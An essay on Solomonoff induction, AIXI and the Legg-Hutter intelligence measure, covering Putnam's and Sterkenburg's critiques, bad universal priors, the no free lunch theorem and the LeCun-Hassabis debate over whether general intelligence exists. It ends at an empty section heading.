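Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is then

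M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, counting each program only as far as the machine has read it by the time it prints the last bit of x. If someone tossed a coin to choose each bit of a program, M(x) would be the probability that the machine printed x.

Suppose that the data so far are 0101 and that only two programs fit. One is 12 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints "01" twice, then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next bit is 1 instead, it rules out the shorter program, and the longer one gets all the weight. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite string, which is a first sign of a problem with this method.

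### What the mixture guarantees

The standard way to score a predictor is log loss, −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the bit that came up. A predictor that always says fifty-fifty loses one bit per prediction, and one that is certain and right loses nothing. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the mixture's total loss on a string x is −log₂ ξ(x). Its regret against predictor i is its total loss minus that predictor's total loss. The proof that regret has a limit takes two lines:

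ξ(x) ≥ w(i) × μᵢ(x), since no other term in the sum is negative.

Regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

The mixture's total extra loss relative to a predictor with a weight of 2^(−100) therefore never exceeds 100 bits, on any sequence of any length. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from, which matters because the world may not be computable. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature does not seem to be limited to what statisticians can compute. The guarantee is only relative to the predictors in the pool, so if the best of them predicts poorly, the mixture may too.

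The guarantee is weak for long programs. By the same formula, a program of 125 kilobytes, or a million bits, has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000). The bound therefore allows the mixture to lose a million bits more than that program, which is as bad as tossing a coin for a million predictions.

If some program of N bits produces the sequence, the mixture also makes fewer than N outright mistakes, after which every prediction is right (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Universal Predictors*). A mistake here means giving more than half the probability to the wrong bit. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted that bit, which held more than half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one and never falls below the true program's 2^(−N), so this can happen fewer than N times. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random processes such as a biased coin.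 The squared differences between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over an endless sequence and averaged over what the process might produce, total at most K × ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the process (its Kolmogorov complexity).

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents in 2000. In each cycle, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, keeps a mixture over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

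Legg and Hutter turned this around to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action (or the probabilities of its next actions) after any history.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds one.
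- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ for a chosen universal machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect there.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue gets nearly the maximum reward in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it counts for little, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. It therefore scores lower than a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

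AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure, provided both use the same universal machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) explains that no agent has a higher average reward under the measure's weights, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. AIXI also explores without being specifically instructed to, because an experiment that is likely to raise later rewards already has a high expected reward. It stops experimenting once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

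Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, though more a definition than an algorithm. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe another ideal agent, which never infers how its environment works. It uses universal induction to predict directly how much reward each action will bring, and they prove that in the long run it comes within a small margin of the best possible behaviour. Both agents combine inference with a goal supplied from outside as reward, and neither works out for itself what is worth wanting.

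### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method meets both requirements.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit of the sequence is the one the predictor considers less likely after seeing the previous bits, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. It therefore loses at least one bit on every prediction, while the program that generates the sequence would lose nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

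One example is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula. If k of the first n bits were ones, it assigns a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence 010101... defeats the rule, though a child could continue it. Adding "the bits alternate" to the rule's hypotheses improves it, but the improved predictor is also computable and so has a diagonal sequence of its own. A preference for simplicity doesn't justify dismissing these sequences as far-fetched, because a simple predictor has a simple diagonal sequence, generated by a program that consists of the predictor and a short instruction to do the opposite.

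The argument rules out a computable method that works on every computable sequence. For any given predictor, it constructs a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step. It does not establish how often such sequences occur, so it does not show that the predictor will often fail. There is no reason to expect rainfall to contradict a predictor at every step, though an opponent in a game might.

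The mixture over all computable predictors works on all of them, so it cannot be computable. The obstacle is the list of hypotheses, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and no general procedure can determine in advance which ones will. This difficulty goes away if the pool contains only programs that are sure to produce an output. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs a computable rule that combines all the primitive-recursive forecasters, which are roughly those whose loops have their number of repetitions fixed before they start. This class is very large, but Putnam's argument applies here too, so the combining rule cannot belong to it.

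### Why the Solomonoff–Levin version does not escape

Solomonoff knew that the mixture over computable predictors was not computable. The version that now bears his name, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, avoids the problem of the list by including every program, even those that stop producing output. The probabilities of x0 and x1 may then add up to less than the probability of x, because some programs print x and nothing more. But M(x) becomes "semi-computable". A computer can run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it prints x, and the running total rises towards M(x) and never falls. The wider class also contains a universal member, which is a mixture of everything in the class, so Putnam's argument no longer applies at this level.

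A prediction, however, is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. After an hour, the running totals for M(x1) and M(x) might be 0.03 and 0.04, which gives a probability of 0.75. After a day they might be 0.03 and 0.10, which gives 0.30, and after a year 0.08 and 0.15, which gives 0.53.

Sterkenburg proves that this flaw cannot be fixed. Suppose a computer could calculate estimates that rise towards the predictions. It could then feed the predictor ones until the estimate for another 1 passed one half. This would eventually happen, because "all ones" is a computable pattern and the predictor learns every computable pattern. The computer could then make the next bit a 0 and repeat the process indefinitely. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never learn it, because it would give 1 a probability above one half before every 0.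 This contradicts the predictor's reliability, so no computer can approach the predictions from below. A computer can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but they may rise and fall on the way, and no one can tell how close they are.

Anyone using the predictor would have to decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence. If no program could make it, nobody can use the method. Sterkenburg argues that the Solomonoff–Levin predictors equally fail both of Putnam's conditions, rather than being the best available compromise between them, and that the natural conclusion is that there is no universal method of prediction. If only reliability matters and computability does not, the plain mixture over computable hypotheses is reliable too, and its probabilities sum to one. Sterkenburg's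 conclusion seems right about methods that anyone could use, but the regret bound still holds mathematically.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. This is the invariance theorem. *Universal Intelligence* argues that the constant will be small for reasonable machines, so complexity is nearly independent of the machine.

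Much depends on what counts as "reasonable". Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a run of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones for ever". On a machine that has the second pattern built in as a basic instruction, the second program is shorter, and the predictor may expect a 1 next. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. If the interpreter between the two machines takes 1,000 bits, the theory allows about 1,000 extra mistakes. That number is negligible over an infinite sequence, but the theory doesn't help someone who has to make a decision after ten observations.

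Defenders reply that all Solomonoff predictors agree in the long run, which is true in nearly every case. They also reply that, although none of these predictors is computable, computers can approximate them. Neth argues that these replies conflict. Each computable approximation gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, while a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Once two reasoners disagree about what is impossible, the theorem that more data will bring them together no longer applies, and shared evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. Approximations may still agree on ordinary data, but the theory does not guarantee it.

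### How much work Occam's razor does

Solomonoff induction is appealing in large part because it seems to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, and its next value is 58. Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, which seems to explain why 10 is the better answer.

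Sterkenburg doubts that the halving explains the method's success. The proof of the regret bound requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. A mixture that gave its largest weights to a million convoluted programs would have the same kind of guarantee, with different constants. He also cites a theorem that replacing the coin tosses that generate programs with almost any other computable source of bits yields the same family of Solomonoff–Levin predictors. With such a source, shorter programs need not get more weight, so the family is not essentially tied to program length.

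However, some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Infinitely many positive weights can add up to one only if they shrink towards zero, so any mixture must give nearly all long programs less weight than any particular short one. This is weaker than Occam's razor, because it leaves open how to rank the first million or billion hypotheses, which are the only ones a finite reasoner will ever consider.

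A recent result appears to strengthen the link. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, relate program length to a measure of simplicity from statistics, the learning coefficient λ. In well-behaved models λ is half the number of adjustable parameters, and it is often lower in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the parameters do the same job. For n independent observations, they prove that

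−log M(data) ≤ n × L + λ × log n − (m − 1) × log log n + a constant

where L is the average loss of the best-fitting parameters and m is a whole number that is one in the well-behaved case. A model with ten parameters and a thousand observations would pay about 50 bits for its parameters. The constant covers the length of the model's description.

The mathematics connects two notions of simplicity that had seemed unrelated. But the term with λ comes from standard Bayesian averaging over the model's own parameters. That term enters the bound because the universal mixture gives this Bayesian model positive weight, and a different universal machine would change only the constant. The result therefore fits Sterkenburg's diagnosis quite well.

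### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

In prediction, a bad choice of machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such limit on how much a bad choice can harm the performance of an agent that has to act. The two cases differ because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent observes only the results of its own actions.

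Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior. For any computable rule of behaviour, however silly, there is a universal machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. In this environment everything is normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but the first departure leads to "hell", where the reward is zero for ever. Every other computable environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal. If the prior gives the environment with hell 99 per cent of the weight, departing from the rule is worth at most about 0.01 on a scale from zero to one, and AIXI will obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more reward than that. It never finds out that hell does not exist, because the hypotheses with and without hell make identical predictions for an agent that obeys.

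In a game that awards one point for each bit guessed correctly, such a prior can keep AIXI following a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. Leike and Hutter deduce that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure. For any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is also a universal machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They further show that no agent can be outdone by another that does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because for any behaviour there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives. This property was supposed to be a merit of AIXI, but every agent has it.

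These machines are contrived, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic AIXI. Still, it is hard to say what makes them illegitimate. The obvious test is whether a rigged machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The rigged machine in the example above needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary one's programs. The ordinary machine's interpreter has to contain the dogma, but this is short if the dogma is "do nothing", so a rigged machine can pass the test. The test also requires an ordinary machine to have been identified already. Hutter, who co-wrote these results, called them "entirely negative", and the paper concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine.

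AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. It also succeeds at guessing bits if it maximises only the next reward, because threats about the future then have no effect on its choices. Adding extra exploration can overcome any prior in the long run, but the agent must then try actions that it has good reason to think disastrous. This policy does badly in a world where some mistakes are fatal, so it is doubtful whether extra exploration is better than leaving the agent with a bad prior.

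AIXI's list of hypotheses is supposed to be complete, but it also leaves out any world that contains AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and can therefore form consistent predictions about one another. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can reason that its copy will do whatever it does, and so cooperate. This makes the ideal more complete but no easier to reach, because the construction relies on an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what machines with access to the same oracle will do.

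### An unreachable ideal as a guide

Few defenders think that anyone will ever run AIXI. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends it on the same ground. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as an upper limit on what any superintelligent machine could do. They admit that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and suggest that it is like thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a combustion engine either. The comparison is somewhat generous to AIXI, because engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the greatest efficiency possible between two temperatures, while the Legg–Hutter measure is incomputable and depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

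Sterkenburg considers two uses for the gold standard. The first is to describe progress in machine learning as a gradual approach to the ideal. But any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limit on running time, so the description would fit every possible history of the field, including one in which methods got worse. The second is to guide research. For that, researchers need to know which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to approach, and which approximations are better in the short term. The theory supports all the predictors equally, and it does so because of a reliability that no approximation has. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks whether that required so much mathematics.

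The advice has nevertheless produced at least one good experiment. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs, with limits on their length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict what the programs would print. Larger networks predicted better, and large networks of the type used in language models transferred some of their skill to other tasks. On a simpler family of sequences, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest networks matched it. The idea of training on the output of random programs came directly from Solomonoff's theory, but the theory did not settle the details. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers changed the odds of drawing different programs, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They justified this by proving that the new odds correspond to a Solomonoff prior on some other universal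 machine. But that proof works for nearly any odds, so the researchers still had to choose the odds themselves.

For deep learning, Sterkenburg recommends studying such choices directly. He discusses a finding that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. He thinks this may well be important, but sees no use in treating it as a sign of the one true simplicity prior. He would instead treat this tendency as an inductive bias and ask which kinds of data it suits.

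In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) quantify how much accuracy a predictor loses by approximating the ideal mixture. If its total log loss, averaged over the prior, is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, its extra prediction error, averaged in the same way, is also only of the order of η. In a single environment with weight w, however, the extra error can be as large as η / w, whereas the ideal mixture's own error grows only with log(1 / w).

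For example, the ideal mixture might assign a certain string of bits a probability of one in a million. A spoiled version of the ideal predictor could make the same predictions except after that string, when it assigns fifty-fifty odds to each of the next 1,000 bits. This change adds at most 0.001 bits of loss on average, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. But in an environment that always begins with the string, the spoiled predictor then does no better than a coin toss for 1,000 predictions in a row. In an environment with a weight of 2^(−100), a predictor could make more than 10²⁶ bad predictions with the same small average loss.

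The weights therefore matter much more for an approximation than for the ideal. An exact mixture recovers from a low weight after a modest number of mistakes, so its defenders have little reason to worry about the choice of machine. An approximate mixture may not recover within any useful time. Li and Teng conclude that developers should add training data for tasks that are important but rare. Developers have to choose those tasks themselves, because Solomonoff's theory does not determine which ones qualify.

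## Does the no free lunch theorem show that no intelligence is general?

The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996, shows that all methods of learning are equally accurate on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem. It does not prove that no learner can be general, as people often claim, because nearly all possible problems contain no pattern to learn, so the average has little to do with the problems that people and machines actually meet. The theorem does show that experience is never enough by itself, and that a learner must also start with a prior that favours some possibilities over others.

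### Eight mushrooms

Suppose a forager classifies mushrooms by whether the cap is red or brown, whether it has spots and whether the stem has a ring. That makes eight kinds. She knows that three of the brown kinds are safe and two of the red kinds are poisonous. Each of the other three kinds could be safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways they could turn out. The natural rule is that red mushrooms are poisonous and brown ones are safe. A contrarian who has seen the same five kinds predicts the opposite of this rule for each of the other three.

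| Brown, spots, ring | Red, spots, no ring | Red, spots, ring | Natural rule: number correct | Contrarian: number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | 1 | 2 |
| safe | safe | poisonous | 2 | 1 |
| safe | poisonous | safe | 2 | 1 |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | 3 | 0 |
| poisonous | safe | safe | 0 | 3 |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | 1 | 2 |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | 1 | 2 |
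| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other way of predicting also averages 1.5, because each unknown mushroom is poisonous in exactly half the rows.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general case by the same counting. If there are n possible inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly one in k of those functions gives each label. A Bayesian who gives every function equal prior probability therefore learns nothing about unseen cases, however much she observes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out how strange this prior is. After seeing a million 1s in a row, she would still think a 0 as likely as a 1 to come next.

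### Why past success cannot supply the first prior

The forager still needs a prior if she defends her rule by saying that colour has been a good guide to poison before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the count applies to whole problems as well as to single cases. Among all the possible series of problems that agree with the ones she has solved so far, every possible next problem is equally common, so learning how to learn needs a prior too.

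They apply this to a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Every day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen passes a test on a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed the earlier tests without making the rest any better at new ones.

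Real evolution did not begin with such a population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones, so simple functions were favoured from the start. If so, the earliest prior came from physics rather than experience. This is compatible with the inference view, since Bayes' rule always needs a prior, but experience would then not explain the whole of intelligence.

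### Is the real world unusually easy to learn?

The standard reply to the theorem is that the real world is not drawn evenly from all possibilities. Most possible data cannot be compressed much. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If real data are far more compressible, and a learner favours the kinds of pattern they contain, that learner can do well on many real problems.

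Goldblum and colleagues tested both halves of this reply. For the data, they used a common compression program on a large set of Amazon reviews and a set of recorded speech. The reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes and the speech to 8.36 gigabytes, counting the program needed to unpack them. If the reviews had been random, the chance of compressing them that far would have been less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the data, the compressed files grew to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the contents. This result refutes the theorem's assumption of an even draw, but that assumption was very easy to refute, since nobody supposed that product reviews were random characters. The result leaves open whether reviews, speech and everything else share one kind of structure.

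A more telling experiment took networks designed for images and gave them tables. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of a table, such as the details of an airline flight, into a small picture with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have nothing to do with one another, whereas the network's design assumes that they do. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers could guarantee much of that accuracy with a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

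true error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network. If a network compresses to 5,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error is at most 13 percentage points above its training error. With 10,000 examples the margin is 42 points, which makes the bound almost useless. The bound does not depend on whether the data are images or tables, so a network that finds a short description of the data will generalise in either domain.

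The evidence that networks favour simplicity before any training is weaker than it appears. Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, generate sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average length of the shortest block |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | 98.36 |
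| GPT-2 before training (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 after training, smallest | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 after training, largest | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is clearly statistically significant, but tiny. Nearly all of the preference for repetition in this test came from training on text. The trained GPT-3 models also gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this effect was stronger in larger models. These results fit a learner that acquires a preference for simplicity from its data at least as well as they fit one that starts with it.

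Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, develops the argument he had made with Goldblum. The old response to the theorem was to build firm assumptions into each model, for example that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Wilson recommends a "soft" bias instead, which lets the model represent almost anything but favours simple solutions that fit the data. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not have the assumption about position built in, but after training on images they can satisfy it even better than networks designed around it. He also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than small networks do, so flexibility and a bias towards simplicity can increase together. He notes that engineers have moved from hand-made features to a different kind of network for each domain, and then to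 "transformers for everything", which is the opposite of what people had thought the theorem implied they should do.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but ask what "low complexity" is relative to, and why anyone should expect it. Sterkenburg argues that every predictor favours simplicity by some measure, which would make the claim about networks empty if researchers chose the measure afterwards. Goldblum and colleagues mostly used measures defined independently of the networks, such as the size of a compressed file, so they found a real match between networks and data. They cannot prove that the match will continue, but this is the old problem of induction, which applies to specialists as much as to generalists.

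Ebtekar and colleagues offer a guarantee in place of that proof. They prove that when Solomonoff's ideal predictor has access to all its user's information, a rival can beat it by a large margin only if the rival's code already contains information about the data that the user lacked, such as next year's sporting results. Like the regret bound for Solomonoff induction, this guarantee only compares the predictor with its rivals.

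*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) suggests that datasets are also simple partly because of how people classify things, collect data and assemble it. For example, people collect labelled photographs of animals because they can tell the animals apart, and they have little reason to label the photographs with something the images don't show. If this is right, success on standard datasets makes the world seem easier to learn about than it is, though it may be quite a good guide to performance on the problems that people will want solved.

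The simplest pattern is not always the right one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it minimised the length of its rule plus the length of the data given the rule. Suppose that the shortcut "cows stand on grass" takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per photograph, while a proper description of a cow takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 5,000 photographs. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this theory predicts. A general learner biased towards simplicity can therefore make systematic errors where data are scarce.

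### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorem reached a wider public in December 2025, through an argument that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." For example, he said, people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

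Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and the large models behind current AI as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, and that Magnus Carlsen plays it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

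Hassabis is right about the distinction, but Turing machines are a poor way to support it. The processor in a washing machine could run any program if it had enough memory, but it learns nothing. Running any program is different from finding the right one from experience, and Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable learner can find the right one for every computable sequence. The comparison does support a different kind of generality. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any instructions that someone else has worked out, which is one reason a discovery made by one person becomes available to everyone else.

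### The case for specialisation

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues put the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They begin with two reasons for calling people general: an educated adult can do many different things, and humanity can produce a specialist in anything. They reply that both reasons are circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality by what humans do and then holds up humans as the model of it. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, and not at chess.

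They then argue that Carlsen only seems good at chess because humans in general are bad at it. He is superb compared with other people, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could in principle compute anything, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions. They add that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

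The chess example shows that human ability is shallow in places, which nobody denies, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that human ability is broad. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky expected a computer to be world champion within ten years, and as LeCun remarks, it took longer. Throughout that time, the best chess player in the world was a human with no inborn preparation for the game, and humans also wrote the programs that eventually won.

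In the positive half of their argument, Goldfeder and colleagues claim that specialists outperform generalists. They cite the no free lunch theorem and argue that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They also point to AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, and to cases where training one network on several tasks made it worse at some of them. They would be surprised if a system that also folds laundry could predict protein shapes as well as a specialist. They accept that methods which rely on computing power tend to beat methods which rely on human expertise. They claim that a system needs less and less built-in knowledge about proteins, but still gains from working only on proteins.

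The theorem does not show that no intelligence is general. Averaged over all possible functions, a specialist in proteins predicts unseen cases no better than a coin toss. It does better on real proteins only because they follow patterns, and if the world has patterns, a generalist can use them too. The argument from energy assumes that each task needs its own share of effort, but a child who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each book. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning one task can help with others that share its structure. How often it helps and how often it interferes is an empirical question, and AlphaFold is one good piece of evidence on it.

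Goldfeder and colleagues also count it as specialisation when one large model sends different inputs to different parts of itself, which makes their thesis hard to refute. For instance, Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network with a large transformer and gave the combination a mild preference for the small network. On an easy set of photographs, the small network scored 93.8 per cent by itself and the transformer 72.0 per cent. On a much larger set, they scored 69.8 and 81.1 per cent. The combination scored 93.9 and 81.1 per cent, close to the better network each time, although it fell about three points short on a third set. Goldblum and colleagues call this a single learner that suits large and small problems, but Goldfeder and colleagues could call it two specialised networks with a mechanism for choosing between them.

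Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal of AI research. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to surpass humans at any task they can do, and adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They do not define "useful". They measure this intelligence by how quickly the system acquires new skills, and expect progress to come from learning on unlabelled data and from internal models of the world that a system can use for planning.

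### Do the missing functions matter?

The claim that a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of functions is correct. An input of 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, can take 2^100 values, or roughly 10^30. A function that answers yes or no to each input can give either answer for each one, so there are 2^(2^100) such functions. A system that stores 10^15 bits has at most 2^(10^15) states, so it can represent at most that many functions. It would need about 10^15 times as much memory to have a separate state for every function.

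This count is useless for comparing physical systems, because every one of them, whether a thermostat, a chess program or a human being, covers a fraction of the functions that is practically zero. If generality meant covering a fair share of them, no physical system would be general, and it would make no sense to call people less general than they suppose. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a blog post in reply to LeCun, objects that his denial of general intelligence works only by widening the comparison to all possible problems.

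Almost all of the missing functions are also ones that nobody could use. A typical one has no description shorter than a table of 10^30 answers, and reading that table at a billion answers a second would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. A function that someone could define in a book of a million characters needs only about eight million bits, so a system with 10^15 bits could store more than a hundred million such books. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) mentions a physical reason why useful problems might be of the simpler kind, which is that the energy of the systems we care about usually follows a fairly simple formula.

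However, a system with room to store a function may still be unable to learn it. A cipher with a fixed key has a very short description, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible amount of computing will recover the key from examples. Protein folding is a milder case. A protein's shape follows from ordinary physics and matters greatly to medicine, but no unaided person can tell from its sequence how it will fold. Failures like these are much better evidence for LeCun's view than the count of functions, because they concern problems that have a pattern and are worth solving. They show that human generality has limits, though people can build tools to overcome some of them.

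### Do present models have it already?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that general intelligence exists and that machines have already achieved it. The four researchers are a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists at the University of California San Diego. According to Johnson's account for the university, they first set out what general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect or cover every task, since no human meets those standards. It need not resemble or exceed human intelligence. Nor does it need a body that moves, as the physicist Stephen Hawking's career shows.

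They then assess the evidence in three tiers, as one might for a person. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier requires expert performance in several fields, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctorate-level problems. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that leading language models had reached the lower two tiers. They answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people are intelligent despite having false memories and biases.

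Chen's summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." LeCun could accept that sentence and still deny that any intelligence is general, but he also rejects the comparison between LLMs and humans. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes him paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence but thought that machines lacked it. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he called existing systems "nowhere near" the human level. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for sliding from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own associations.

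The argument from three tiers is persuasive against anyone who demands more of machines than of people. But its evidence is mostly what a model can do after training on an enormous amount of human writing, and it is hard to tell from an examination whether a model learns well or was just prepared at length. A person who passes the same examination has read a tiny fraction of that text. A better test of generality is how much experience a model needs to learn a domain that nothing prepared it for.

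### What is left once the words are settled

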